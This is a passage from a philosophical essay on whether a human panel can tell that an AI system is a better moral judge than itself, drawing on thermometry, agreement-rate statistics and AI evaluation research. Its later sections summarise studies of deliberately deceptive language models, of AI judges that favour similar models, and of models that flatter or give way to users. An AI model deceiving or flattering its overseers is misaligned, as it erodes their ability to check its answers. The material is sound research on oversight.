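Bondy and Delaplante reply that the distinction makes no difference. They argue that nobody can tell a good track-record argument from a bad one, so neither gives a reason to accept its conclusion. Roxanne's case seems to support them, because nobody doubts the gauge. Bergmann might answer that she ought to suspend judgment about a gauge she has never checked, and that this counts as doubt by his definition. He would then have to explain why we needn't suspend judgment about our senses too. It seems safer to say that doubt is one of the things that can spoil a circular check, and that a check which couldn't have failed is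 useless even when nobody has doubts.

The effect of a disagreement with a system on the panel's circle depends on what the disagreement gives the panel reason to doubt. If the system reverses its verdicts whenever the format of the question changes, the panel has little reason to doubt its own view of the nurse when the system disagrees. If the panel has independent grounds for thinking that the system judges about as well as it does, the disagreement gives it serious reason for doubt about the 60 disputes. A panel that wants to know whether the system is the better judge has to treat those disputes as open, at least for the purpose of the test. If it then used its own verdict about the nurse to show that the system was wrong about the nurse, it would be making the same mistake as the juror who took Hank's word for it.

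The panel needn't doubt everything it believes. Someone who doubts her colour vision can still trust her sense of shape. Similarly, a dispute over the nurse gives the panel no reason to doubt that the family's grief matters, or that it would be wrong to torment them for fun, so it can keep relying on such judgments. The circle may therefore be benign, though the panel and the system may still share mistakes. A candidate whose moral views differed from the panel's as much as Beth's differ from Ann's would leave the panel far fewer judgments to rely on.

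### How thermometers came to correct felt heat

People have used a poor judge to certify a better one before. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how people came to trust thermometers. They began with only their own sensations of hot and cold. The earliest instruments, which Chang calls thermoscopes, had no dependable scale and could show only that one thing was warmer than another. People had reason to take them seriously because the liquid inside generally rose when the instrument touched something that felt hotter.

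Later, people let the instruments overrule their sensations. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. The water can't be both, and a thermometer gives a single reading. People had trusted the thermometer because it agreed with sensation in the plain cases, and its readings now gave them a reason to distrust sensation in the others.

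Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and may then correct it. In mathematics, a method of successive approximation approaches an answer that we could in principle find some other way, but the makers of thermometers had no independent way to learn the true temperature. Chang compares the process to examining his glasses. He can't see the fine scratches on the lenses without wearing them, but he can see the scratches if he puts the glasses on and looks in a mirror.

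The instrument makers also corrected their own reference points. They used the freezing and boiling points of water to set their scales, but found that the boiling point changes with air pressure and even with the vessel. The temperature of the steam turned out to be steadier than that of the water, so they used steam.

Thermometers were harder to check between the two fixed points. Those filled with mercury, alcohol and air could agree at both points and disagree in between, because the three substances expand differently. To find out which one expanded evenly with temperature, an experimenter would have to compare each with the true temperature, which only a correct thermometer could measure. The panel has the same difficulty when it tries to find out who is right about the 60 disputes.

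In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without solving this problem directly. He reasoned that a thing can have only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer measures temperature correctly, all thermometers of that type must agree. He built and compared instruments of the same type that differed in their details. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers still agreed when he changed the density of the air inside them, so he preferred air thermometers.

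Regnault's test can rule out a type of thermometer, but it can't show that the remaining types are right, because they might all err in the same way. The test also depended on his varying how the thermometers were built. If he had used only one kind of glass, the mercury thermometers might have agreed very well. Similarly, if a developer gives a language model the nurse's case a hundred times and gets the same verdict each time, this shows only that the model is consistent. Comparing models trained on different material would be closer to what Regnault did.

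### What ethics shares with thermometry

The thermometer is a good counterexample to the claim that a judge must count every disagreement with its own verdicts as an error. Whether moral judges can avoid doing so depends on how far the conditions that made this possible for temperature also hold in ethics.

People's sense of heat was roughly right even before they had instruments, since they could already tell that boiling water is hotter than ice. Moral judges have clear cases too, if Cholbi is right that basic moral knowledge is widespread. But moral reference points have proved less reliable than boiling water. Many people once found it obvious that one person could own another, and a panel of that time might have tested candidates by whether they agreed.

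It also helped that people could notice their sensations contradicting each other. Moral judgments can conflict too, since people sometimes judge the same act differently when its description changes. If a panel reworded its dilemmas and changed its mind mostly where the system had disagreed with it, while the system's verdicts held steady, the panel would have some reason to doubt its own judgment in those cases. But steady verdicts can still be wrong. A thermometer with a jammed column gives steady readings, and people discover the fault because the readings stop matching what they can plainly feel. If a system applied a rigid and mistaken rule about farm animals, the panel might never discover the error without plain cases about farm animals to compare it with.

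Regnault's principle that a thing has only one temperature is harder to apply to moral judgment. Some metaethical views deny that every moral question has a single correct answer, and on those views two good judges may differ without either being at fault. Even if every dilemma has one correct verdict, agreement among candidates is good evidence that they are right only if they are different enough that they could have disagreed. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share the same errors, as thermometers made from one kind of glass can.

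Ethics differs most from thermometry in lacking connections to other subjects. Anyone can see heat melt wax, raise the pressure of a gas and drive engines. In the nineteenth century, thermodynamics gave physicists a theory of temperature that didn't depend on how any particular substance expands, and they could use it to correct even the gas thermometer. If morality is a cognitive island, as Nguyen suspects, it has no comparable connections. The panel can still compare its judgments with one another, but if they are all distorted in the same direction, nothing outside them will reveal it.

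### When the circle makes a judge worse

Nguyen describes what may then happen. He calls it a runaway personal echo chamber, and says that a person is at risk of one under three conditions:

- the person relies on other experts to check and reinforce their own abilities;
- the person uses those same abilities to decide which experts to trust;
- nothing independent of those abilities would reveal that they had failed.

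Under these conditions, a judge who starts out mostly right will tend to choose good advisers and will improve by listening to them, while one who starts out mostly wrong will choose bad advisers and get worse. One of Nguyen's examples is a man who admires instructors who teach men to lie and manipulate for sex. The more carefully he checks his ideas with the people he respects, the worse he becomes. Both kinds of judge follow the same procedure and find that the people they trust confirm much of what they already thought.

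In Nguyen's account, this can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. In the media echo chambers that Jamieson and Cappella describe, by contrast, broadcasters set out to make their audience distrust everyone else. Nguyen thinks choosing advisers online may speed up the process because people have so many to choose from. A panel could do much the same by choosing a system whose moral sense it admires and then letting that system help it choose the next one.

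Nguyen finds no way out of the circle. He considers Bert Baumgaertner's proposal that people let everyone influence them, without first filtering for reliability. In Baumgaertner's computer models, this improved people's beliefs only if the more confident agents were also more often right, an assumption Nguyen calls wildly implausible. Without that assumption, the beliefs that spread were the most deeply entrenched ones. People could also try to stop trusting their own judgment more than anyone else's, but Nguyen doubts that anyone could do this, and thinks it would be a terrible loss if they did.

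Nguyen's conclusion may be too bleak for ordinary judges. People can sometimes discover their mistakes when those mistakes conflict with other things they believe, as the man in Nguyen's example has learned that he is a poor judge of racial sensitivity. Voting theory has a similar condition, that voters start out mostly right, and whether they meet it may also depend on the kind of question, since a panel might start out mostly right about honesty but mostly wrong about animals.

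The standard method for finding such conflicts is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the idea for logic and induction in the 1950s, and John Rawls named it and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People begin with the moral judgments they make calmly, confidently and without a personal stake, and look for principles that account for them. Any judgment or principle can be revised. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, people revise whichever seems less secure, and they continue until everything fits together.

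Suppose the panel condemned the nurse's lie on the principle that it is wrong to deceive people about things that matter to them. That principle conflicts with another of the panel's verdicts, which allowed a carer to tell a man with dementia, who keeps asking for his dead wife, that she has gone shopping. The panel could change its verdict about the carer, or it could add an exception for truths that would only cause pain. If it adds the exception, it may have to permit the nurse's lie, as the system did.

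Suppose the panel works through all 60 disputes in this way, adopts the system's verdict in 40, and leaves the 340 shared verdicts alone. By its new standards, the system was right about 380 dilemmas (95%), and the panel's original verdicts were right about only 360 (90%). The panel therefore has good grounds, by its own standards, for ranking the system above its earlier self. It still can't rank the system above its current self, because it accepts all 400 of its current verdicts and counts the system wrong in the other 20 disputes.

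If the panel usually abandoned its first verdicts in these disputes after reflection, it should expect to do the same in similar disputes. It would then have some reason to defer to the system when there is no time to reflect, which is more than the sceptical argument allows. But this depends on reflection having improved the panel's verdicts, and reflection can go wrong as badly as the choice of advisers.

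Richard Brandt pressed this objection in the 1970s. If people's initial convictions have no claim to be true, he argued, making them fit together doesn't give them one, any more than consistency turns a novel into history. Norman Daniels replied that people should seek a *wide* equilibrium, in which their moral beliefs also have to fit their best theories about human beings and society. This exposes moral judgments to some evidence from outside morality. A slaveholder who believes that the people he owns can't reason or govern themselves is making a factual mistake that evidence can correct. But another slaveholder could accept every fact about them, deny that their interests count, and keep them as slaves with all his beliefs in equilibrium.

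## What patterns of agreement can reveal

A panel that believes some of its verdicts are mistaken can do more with a candidate's results than score them. It should expect even an excellent candidate to disagree with it fairly often, and it can work out how often. The sceptical argument is only about scores, and holds that a judge has no grounds for ranking a candidate above itself except a higher score, which a panel that marks by its own verdicts can never award.

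### Working backwards from an agreement rate

The formula for the expected agreement rate between a judge and a candidate with independent errors also works in reverse. If the panel knows the agreement rate, *A*, and its own accuracy, *p*, the candidate's accuracy is

*q* = (*A* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1).

Suppose the panel judges 80% of its 400 dilemmas correctly, and a new system matches the panel's verdict on 308 of them, or 77%. The system's accuracy is then (0.77 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.95. A system only as accurate as the panel would have matched it on about 272.

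The panel can reach this conclusion without settling any of the 92 disputes. It should expect the system to be right in 76 of them and itself to be right in the other 16, though it can't tell which 16. In a typical dispute, then, there is an 83% chance that the panel is wrong.

Weak judges can use the formula too, but they need far more cases. The standard error of the estimate, the likely size of its chance error, is √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*) / (2*p* − 1) for *n* cases. For the panel this is about 0.035, and the system's lead of 0.15 is more than four times as large. A panel that was right only 55% of the time would need about 20,000 cases to estimate the same system's accuracy as precisely. In principle, a poor judge can recognise a much better one if it does slightly better than chance and knows by how much.

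The panel has no answer key to measure its own accuracy against, though, so it has to assume a figure, and the result depends heavily on that figure. If the panel is actually right 90% of the time, the same 77% agreement rate puts the system at 84%, less accurate than the panel. The system is more accurate only if the panel's accuracy is below about 87%. Two panels with the same agreement rate could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one assumed a lower accuracy for itself.

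The formula can at least signal shared mistakes. If the panel is right 80% of the time and the original system agrees with it 85% of the time, their errors can't be independent, because the system would then need an accuracy of 108%.

### Three judges and no answer key

With a second panel, nobody needs to know anyone's accuracy in advance. Let *a* stand for twice a judge's accuracy minus one, so that a flawless judge has an *a* of 1, a coin has 0, and a judge who is always wrong has −1. Suppose that half the dilemmas are permissible and half wrong, that each judge is equally reliable on both kinds, and that all three judges make independent errors. Any two of them should then agree at a rate of

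(1 + *a*₁*a*₂) / 2.

Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting one therefore gives the product of the two judges' *a*'s:

| Pair | Agreement rate | Product of the two *a*'s |
|---|---|---|
| AI system and panel 1 | 0.725 | 0.45 |
| AI system and panel 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Panel 1 and panel 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the system's two products and dividing by the panels' product cancels the panels' *a* values and leaves the square of the system's *a*. This is 0.45 × 0.36 / 0.20 = 0.81, so the system's *a* is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.95. Dividing 0.45 and 0.36 by 0.9 gives *a* values of 0.5 and 0.4 for the panels, or accuracies of 0.75 and 0.70.

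Each panel agrees with the system more often than with the other panel. If the three judges' errors are independent, all they share is a tendency to find the right answer, so the system must find it more often than either panel does. With 400 dilemmas, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than it would be if a panel knew its own accuracy. But the two less competent panels have still identified a better judge without giving it a higher score on anything, which would be impossible if the sceptical argument were right.

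### Other explanations for the same rates

The calculation finds the square of the system's *a*, so *a* itself could be positive or negative. If the three *a*'s were −0.9, −0.5 and −0.4, their products, and therefore the agreement rates, would be the same as for 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The system would then be right only 5% of the time and would be the worst judge of the three. Ruling this out requires assuming that the judges do better than chance. That assumption is mild for moral questions in general if basic moral knowledge is widespread, but riskier for a particular topic, such as slavery in a society that practises it.

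The judges might also be following a shared opinion instead of the truth. Suppose their culture has a standard answer to each dilemma. The system gives that answer 95% of the time, the panels give it 75% and 70% of the time, and their departures from it are random. The agreement rates would again be 0.725, 0.68 and 0.60. If the standard answer were right in only 40% of cases, the system would be right in 41% (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60) and the panels, because they give the standard answer less often, would be right in 45% and 46%.

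| Judge | Accuracy if all three track the truth | If all three are worse than chance | If all three track an opinion that is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Panel 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Panel 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

A shared opinion is less of a problem when it is mostly right. If it were right in 85% of cases, the system would be right in about 82% and the panels in about 68% and 64%. The ranking would then be correct, even though all three estimates would be too high.

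However, even a shared opinion that is usually right can hide a candidate with better judgment. For example, a flawless system might be compared with two panels that follow an opinion that is right 80% of the time. If one panel gives the opinion's answer in 90% of cases and the other in 85%, their true accuracies are 74% and 71%. The panels agree with each other in 78% of cases, but with the flawless system in only 74% and 71%. The three-judge calculation would measure how closely each judge followed the opinion, so it would put the panels' accuracies at 90% and 85% and the flawless system's at only 80%.

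More judges help with some of this. Three judges have three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, which leaves no extra rate to test the assumptions. Four judges have six rates and four unknowns. If two of the four shared errors that the others didn't, usually no set of accuracies would fit all six rates, which would reveal the problem. But if all four followed the same opinion, the rates would fit perfectly and the test would miss the problem.

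### Ranking judges without knowing the answers

Doctors often disagree about a patient when nobody can establish the true diagnosis. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Their procedure, which they called slow but sure, starts with provisional answers, often those of the majority, and estimates how often each observer departs from them. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the observers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

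It is less sure if it starts from bad provisional answers, because it may settle on a solution that small changes can't improve but that isn't the best one. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) avoid this by calculating the ranking directly, with a general version of the three-judge method. For each pair of judges they compute the covariance, a measure of how far the two judges' answers vary together. With yes/no questions and independent errors, it equals

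(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)(1 − *b*²).

Here π is a judge's accuracy averaged over the "yes" cases and the "no" cases, and *b* is the difference between the shares of "yes" and "no" cases. When the two kinds of case are equally common, *b* is zero and the covariance is the product of the two *a*'s. A table of these products for all pairs of judges has a structure called rank one, which allows a standard calculation to recover each judge's relative accuracy. The products stay the same if every *a* changes sign, so they can't show which judges do better than chance and which do worse. Parisi and colleagues therefore assume that most judges do better than chance.

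They tested the method on 100 simulated judges who answered 600 questions, with accuracies spread evenly from 30% to 80%. It ranked the best judge first in at least 80% of the runs and in the top five in more than 99%. It did about as well when a third of the judges belonged to a "cartel", whose members all aimed at a target unrelated to the truth. A cartel adds a second component to the table of covariances, so an analyst can detect it. When the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, the method ignores the cartel as long as the honest judges form the stronger component.

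If the cartel were stronger, the same calculation would favor its answers over those of the honest judges. Parisi and colleagues found that every method they tried failed once the cartel was too large. A moral culture could have the same effect without any conspiracy. If most judges learned the same mistaken opinion and a few independent thinkers did not, the calculation would treat the independent thinkers as noise.

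The researchers also found shared errors when they tested the method on real data. They applied 33 machine-learning algorithms to 17 datasets from medicine, finance and other fields, and the covariances sometimes had nearly the right structure. In a few datasets, however, many of the algorithms made identical errors, even though the researchers had trained them on different subsets of the data.

A simpler method is to count how often each person's decisions match everyone else's. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, tested it on diagnoses of breast and skin cancer, geopolitical forecasts and a general knowledge task. The participants included 40 Italian dermatologists, 90 forecasters and 100 people who judged which of two American cities was larger. In each field, the people whose decisions most often matched the others' were also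 the most accurate. Kurvers said in a press release that good experts are "good in a similar way", whereas poor ones are "bad in very different ways".

Under the agreement formula, a judge's average agreement with the others is (1 + *a* × *m*) / 2, where *m* is the average *a* of the other judges. As long as *m* is positive, more accurate judges match the group more often, and the most accurate judge matches it most. In simulations, Kurvers and colleagues found that judges who agreed more with the others still tended to be more accurate when the judges' decisions were correlated, provided that the average judge was right more than half the time.

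In all these fields, the answer eventually becomes known. A biopsy shows whether there was a tumour, and a census shows which city is larger, so the researchers could check that similarity went with accuracy. Nobody can check this in the nurse's case. Kurvers's explanation may also fail in ethics, where people with the same upbringing can make the same mistakes. A judge who matched the majority most often in a slaveholding society would probably have been a typical supporter of slavery.

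### Asking people to predict one another's answers

Asking judges how sure they are and giving more weight to the confident ones might help. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who never met and took the more confident member's answer to each question. This generally beat the better member's own answers, but did worse on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat concluded that confidence follows how widely people share an answer, not whether it is correct.

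Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person to answer a question and to predict how others will answer it. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, as many people wrongly believe. Suppose that 60% say yes, but that the group's average prediction for "yes" is 76%. "No" then has 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 24%, so the method correctly chooses "no". People expect few others to say "no" because those who know that the capital is Harrisburg can guess that others will get it wrong, and those who think it is Philadelphia seldom suspect that anyone disagrees.

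The researchers tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. According to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote, and 24.2% and 22.2% fewer than two ways of weighting votes by confidence. The method needs only one question, unlike those that estimate each judge's accuracy. Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for unique problems such as artistic merit and legal disputes.

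The method seems to extend naturally to moral disputes. Suppose 200 ethicists consider the nurse's lie, and 40% call it permissible, but on average they predict that only 25% will. The method would favor the system's answer over the majority's. If a panel settled all its disputes with the system this way, some could be decided in the system's favor, and the panel could even discover that the system was the better judge.

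But the method relies on the minority knowing something that the majority doesn't. Someone who knows the capital of Pennsylvania can also see why most people get it wrong. In ethics, a minority may know every fact the majority knows and still hold an unusual view. If 10% of people thought that we should be utterly selfish, and everyone expected the figure to be 3%, selfishness would be surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues prove their result under assumptions about how voters form their opinions and predictions, and we can't take those assumptions for granted when people disagree about values.

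Peer prediction uses a related idea to reward honest answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, which the paper calls the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant scores

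log P(target answer | source answer) − log P(target answer),

where the source answer is its own and the target answer is the one that the expert is trying to predict. A positive score means that reading the source answer made the target answer less surprising. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and adds up the scores. Nobody supplies a correct answer at any point. Qiu and colleagues reason that someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip, while someone who can't solve it is little help in predicting those who can.

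If all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest reporting is provably an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to deviate. If the models' beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for a large enough pool drawn from one varied population. The proofs don't cover participants who coordinate to deceive.

In one experiment, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers and then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. When the team instead asked a model to judge the answers directly, it did worse than random guessing if the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu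 and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the case alone depends more on the witnesses, so whether their testimony is honest makes more difference to the juror's predictions.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a weak judge can tell stronger ones apart, but the results vary greatly by subject. In a dataset of 37,079 questions, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.66 across science and technology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect this is because models' starting beliefs differ less in the sciences. If so, the method would work worst on the kind of question a panel would use it for.

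The results also depend on the choice of expert and participants. For individual answers, scores from a 500-million-parameter expert correlated with correctness at 0.19, but those from a 7-billion-parameter expert correlated at −0.16. When two or three of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert rewarded the deceivers, while a much smaller one usually still favoured honesty.

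The theory also concerns honesty, and a participant can honestly report a mistaken belief. If every participant shares a moral prejudice, an answer that expresses it will help the expert predict the others' answers and will score well. Peer prediction might help a panel find out what a system really thinks about the nurse, which is useful when the system has a motive to flatter. The panel would still have to determine whether the system is right.

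### How often language models make the same mistakes

Even a modest overlap in errors can distort these estimates. Suppose the panel and the system each judge 80% of the 400 dilemmas correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about 16 dilemmas and would agree on 68%. If they were both wrong about 34 instead, they would agree on 77%, and the panel's formula would estimate the system's accuracy at 95%, although it would still be 80%, the same as the panel's.

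*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

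Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for shared company and architecture. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A panel of five leading models from five companies might provide far fewer than five independent opinions.

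Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show. They then divided the result by its largest possible value. The score is 0 when two models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 when they agree completely. Among 130 models, the more capable ones had higher agreement scores, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

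These figures don't show how many moral errors models share. When there are only two verdicts, two mistaken judges always give the same answer, so the important question is whether they are mistaken about the same cases, which Kim's main measure leaves out. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so two models can choose the same one without having learned it from a common source. And if an answer key is wrong, accurate models will all disagree with it in the same way, and the researchers will count this as a shared error. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may be more or less alike. Still, the results make it a poor default to assume that models err independently.

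Both teams also found that shared errors distort the marks that models give one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. The sceptical argument implies that a judge that marks by its own verdicts will make these errors, and here the researchers confirmed them with an answer key.

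Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers, and every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model correct 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee impartiality.

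### A Bayesian test on moral texts

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used a method derived from Dawid and Skene's to compare language models with people on a task related to morality. In their data, nearly 700 people had made more than 250,000 annotations of over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and passages from news articles, marking whether each text expressed any of five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

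The human annotators often disagreed about which moral concerns were present. Earlier researchers had settled this by majority vote, or by counting a concern as present if even one person had marked it. Skorski and Landowska instead treated the correct label as unknown and estimated it together with each annotator's error rates. They then added each language model as one more annotator. The three main models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, the models missed 19% of the moral concerns that the method counted as present, while people missed 53%. The models also reported concerns that weren't there more often than people did, at 16% against 10%.

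The ranks are less precise than they sound. Only six people annotated the Reddit comments, so overtaking one person can change a model's rank there a great deal. The models also did worse at detecting whether a comment had any moral content, and DeepSeek and Llama ranked near the bottom on this for the Reddit comments.

The study shows that researchers can rank an AI above most human annotators without first assuming that the humans' labels are correct. The method does make the weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong, which rules out the possibility that all of them are worse than chance. But it has no similar protection against a mistaken opinion that models and annotators share. If the models and some of the annotators tended to treat any angry text as a moral one, the estimated labels might partly record anger, and annotators who correctly distinguished the two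 would seem to be missing moral texts.

To check the results, the researchers had an independent expert look at a selection of texts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had. In one, the writer asked whether the French president should get rid of "the Algerian dictator". No annotator had marked any moral concern in it, but Claude reported care, fairness and authority. The expert agreed with the models in most of these cases. This gives some support to the ranking, but the check again depends on a human judge.

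The task is also easier to certify than moral judgment, because someone can recognise that a post appeals to loyalty without having a view on whether loyalty matters in that case. A model that labelled all 100,000 texts perfectly would show that it understands what people care about, but the panel would still not know whether to trust its verdict on the nurse.

### Can an AI's errors be independent of ours?

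Some of a panel's mistakes come from tiredness, haste, a misread sentence, or a member's sympathy with someone in the case. A language model has lapses too, but there is no particular reason for them to occur on the same dilemmas. Other mistakes come from the panel's education and culture, and a model trained on that culture's writing is likely to share them. Developers may add to this overlap when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, since raters may prefer answers that match their own views. Goel and colleagues found that the growing similarity between capable models was stronger in those trained to follow instructions.

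Patterns of agreement are therefore better for finding a candidate that makes fewer careless mistakes than for finding one that has escaped a common prejudice. A system that applied the panel's outlook more steadily than the panel could would still be useful, much as Samantha is to the teacher in Nguyen's example, and the panel could learn from agreement rates alone that the system was steadier.

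Evaluators could recruit panels of judges whose errors are likely to have different causes. Suppose a Confucian, a Catholic and a utilitarian panel each agreed with the system more than with one another. A single shared opinion would be a less plausible explanation than if all three panels came from the same university department.

However, a system that had read the writings of all three traditions might get the same result by reporting whatever most of them think. If each panel were right 75% of the time with independent errors, such a system would be right about 84% of the time, more often than any of the panels, because their separate mistakes would tend to cancel out. But it would agree with each panel in 81% of cases, and the three-judge calculation would put its accuracy at over 112%. The panels could tell from this impossible result that the system had borrowed their verdicts, though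 milder borrowing might produce a believable number.

Developers could also make the candidates more varied, as Regnault did with his thermometers. They might train models on texts from different languages and periods, or leave out everything written about farm animals and then ask about farm animals. If the models still reached the same verdicts, a common source would be less likely to explain the agreement. But a model trained on less text may also judge worse. Goel and colleagues report that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ, and say that making a model less similar to others without harming its abilities is an open problem.

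Another approach is to measure the dependence and correct for it. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to calibrate each pair of judge and candidate. A panel could do this with the factual parts of its dilemmas, such as whether a grieving family would probably discover a lie. But two judges whose factual mistakes are independent may still make the same mistakes about values.

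Moral questions on which opinion has changed would make a closer test. A developcould train a model only on texts from a society in which most writers accepted slavery, and see how often it condemned slavery. The developer would grade its answers against today's view that slavery is wrong, which hardly anyone disputes. If the model nearly always repeated its sources' opinion, that would be strong evidence that current models repeat ours. If it often condemned slavery anyway, a panel would have some reason to think that a model can avoid the errors in its training text, but the panel still wouldn't know how many of today's errors current models had avoided.

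## Recognising better moral reasoning than one's own

Agreement rates reflect a candidate's verdicts but not its reasons for them. If the panel also hears those reasons, it may find that the candidate noticed something the panel had missed, and conclude that the panel was mistaken. This requires the panel to be able to recognise moral reasoning that is better than it could have produced.

It seems possible to recognise moral reasoning better than one's own, because recognising good work often takes less skill than doing it. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone who can multiply can check that 89 and 97 are right. Sometimes, though, the two tasks take similar skill. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes much the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one.

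Only some parts of moral reasoning seem easier to check than to produce. Suppose the system points out that the grieving family had told the nurse before the patient died that they didn't want to hear about any suffering. The panel had overlooked this detail but can see at once that it counts in the nurse's favour. To decide whether it counts enough to excuse the lie, the panel still has to weigh honesty against kindness, which was the hard part of the question.

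### What a friend's reasons can show

Nguyen relies on this kind of recognition to answer the agreement problem. He accepts that we usually identify someone as competent because they agree with us. But we can then consider how we came to agree, which may give us reason to rank them above ourselves. The table lists five of his cases, including those of Samantha and Jed.

| Case | What the judge observes | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
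|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Samantha reaches in moments the verdict that takes the judge a month | She reasons faster | She shares the judge's errors too |
| Blind Spot | Jed judges well wherever the judge can assess him | He also judges well where the judge can't | His skill doesn't carry over |
| Challenger | Scott's new arguments usually change the judge's mind | He reasons better about disputed questions | He is more persuasive |
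| Explainer | Judith explains the judge's intuitions better than the judge can | She understands them more deeply | She is articulate about a mistaken outlook |
| Sensitive | Xiu points out details that the judge then sees are important | She perceives more | She is good at directing attention |

Scott's case comes closest to what the panel needs. Scott, an academic adviser, keeps challenging the narrator's considered judgments. The narrator usually finds Scott's arguments better than his own and revises his view, and his earlier judgments come to seem naive. He still uses his own reasoning to assess Scott's, but he notices that Scott's is usually better. This also gives him grounds to rank Scott above himself in disputes they haven't yet discussed, since he can expect Scott to persuade him in most of those too.

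Two equally good reasoners should change each other's minds about equally often, so a panel could compare itself with the system by counting how often each changes the other's mind. If the system changed the panel's mind 30 times and the panel changed the system's only five times, this would suggest that the system reasons better. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because language models often give way to the people they talk to. A system that abandoned 30 correct verdicts out of deference would look like the weaker reasoner.

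Judith agrees with the narrator's moral intuitions and, unlike him, can explain why they change between subtly different cases. A panel could test a system for this skill by having it state the principle behind some of the panel's verdicts and then predict the panel's verdicts on new dilemmas. Success would show that the system understood the panel's outlook better than the panel did, but not that the outlook was sound. Nguyen himself remarks that utterly selfish people may find that Ayn Rand expresses their views with convincing clarity and come to revere her books.

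In Xiu's case, which is about art, she points out features of a work that the narrator had missed, and they transform his view of it. In the moral version, the system points the panel to a line in the case description. The panel can check that the line is there, so this evidence depends less on the panel's moral judgment than Scott's does. Kilov and colleagues tested a similar ability by burying important features among irrelevant details. But a defence lawyer can also transform a jury's view of a crime by dwelling on a true and sympathetic detail that should make no difference.

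Nguyen also describes a narrator who feels hurt by something his spouse said but wonders whether he is being oversensitive. His friend Jenny, whom he trusts, thinks the remark was malicious, and he decides to raise it. Nguyen says that most of us have a "blurry spot" about ourselves. An adviser no wiser than us in general could still judge our conduct better than we can, because it isn't theirs. Hospital ethicists might similarly consult a system about dilemmas in which their hospital has a stake. Nguyen adds that the silence of morally trustworthy friends is some evidence that we haven't behaved badly. Silence from a system trained to please its users would be much weaker evidence.

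### The escalating ladder

If a judge can recognise reasoning somewhat better than its own, it might be possible to repeat the step. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, proposes an "escalating ladder":

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on their philosophical skill, and developers modify the systems to earn better grades.
2. If the philosophers can assess work above their own level, the process eventually produces systems somewhat better than most of them.
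3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

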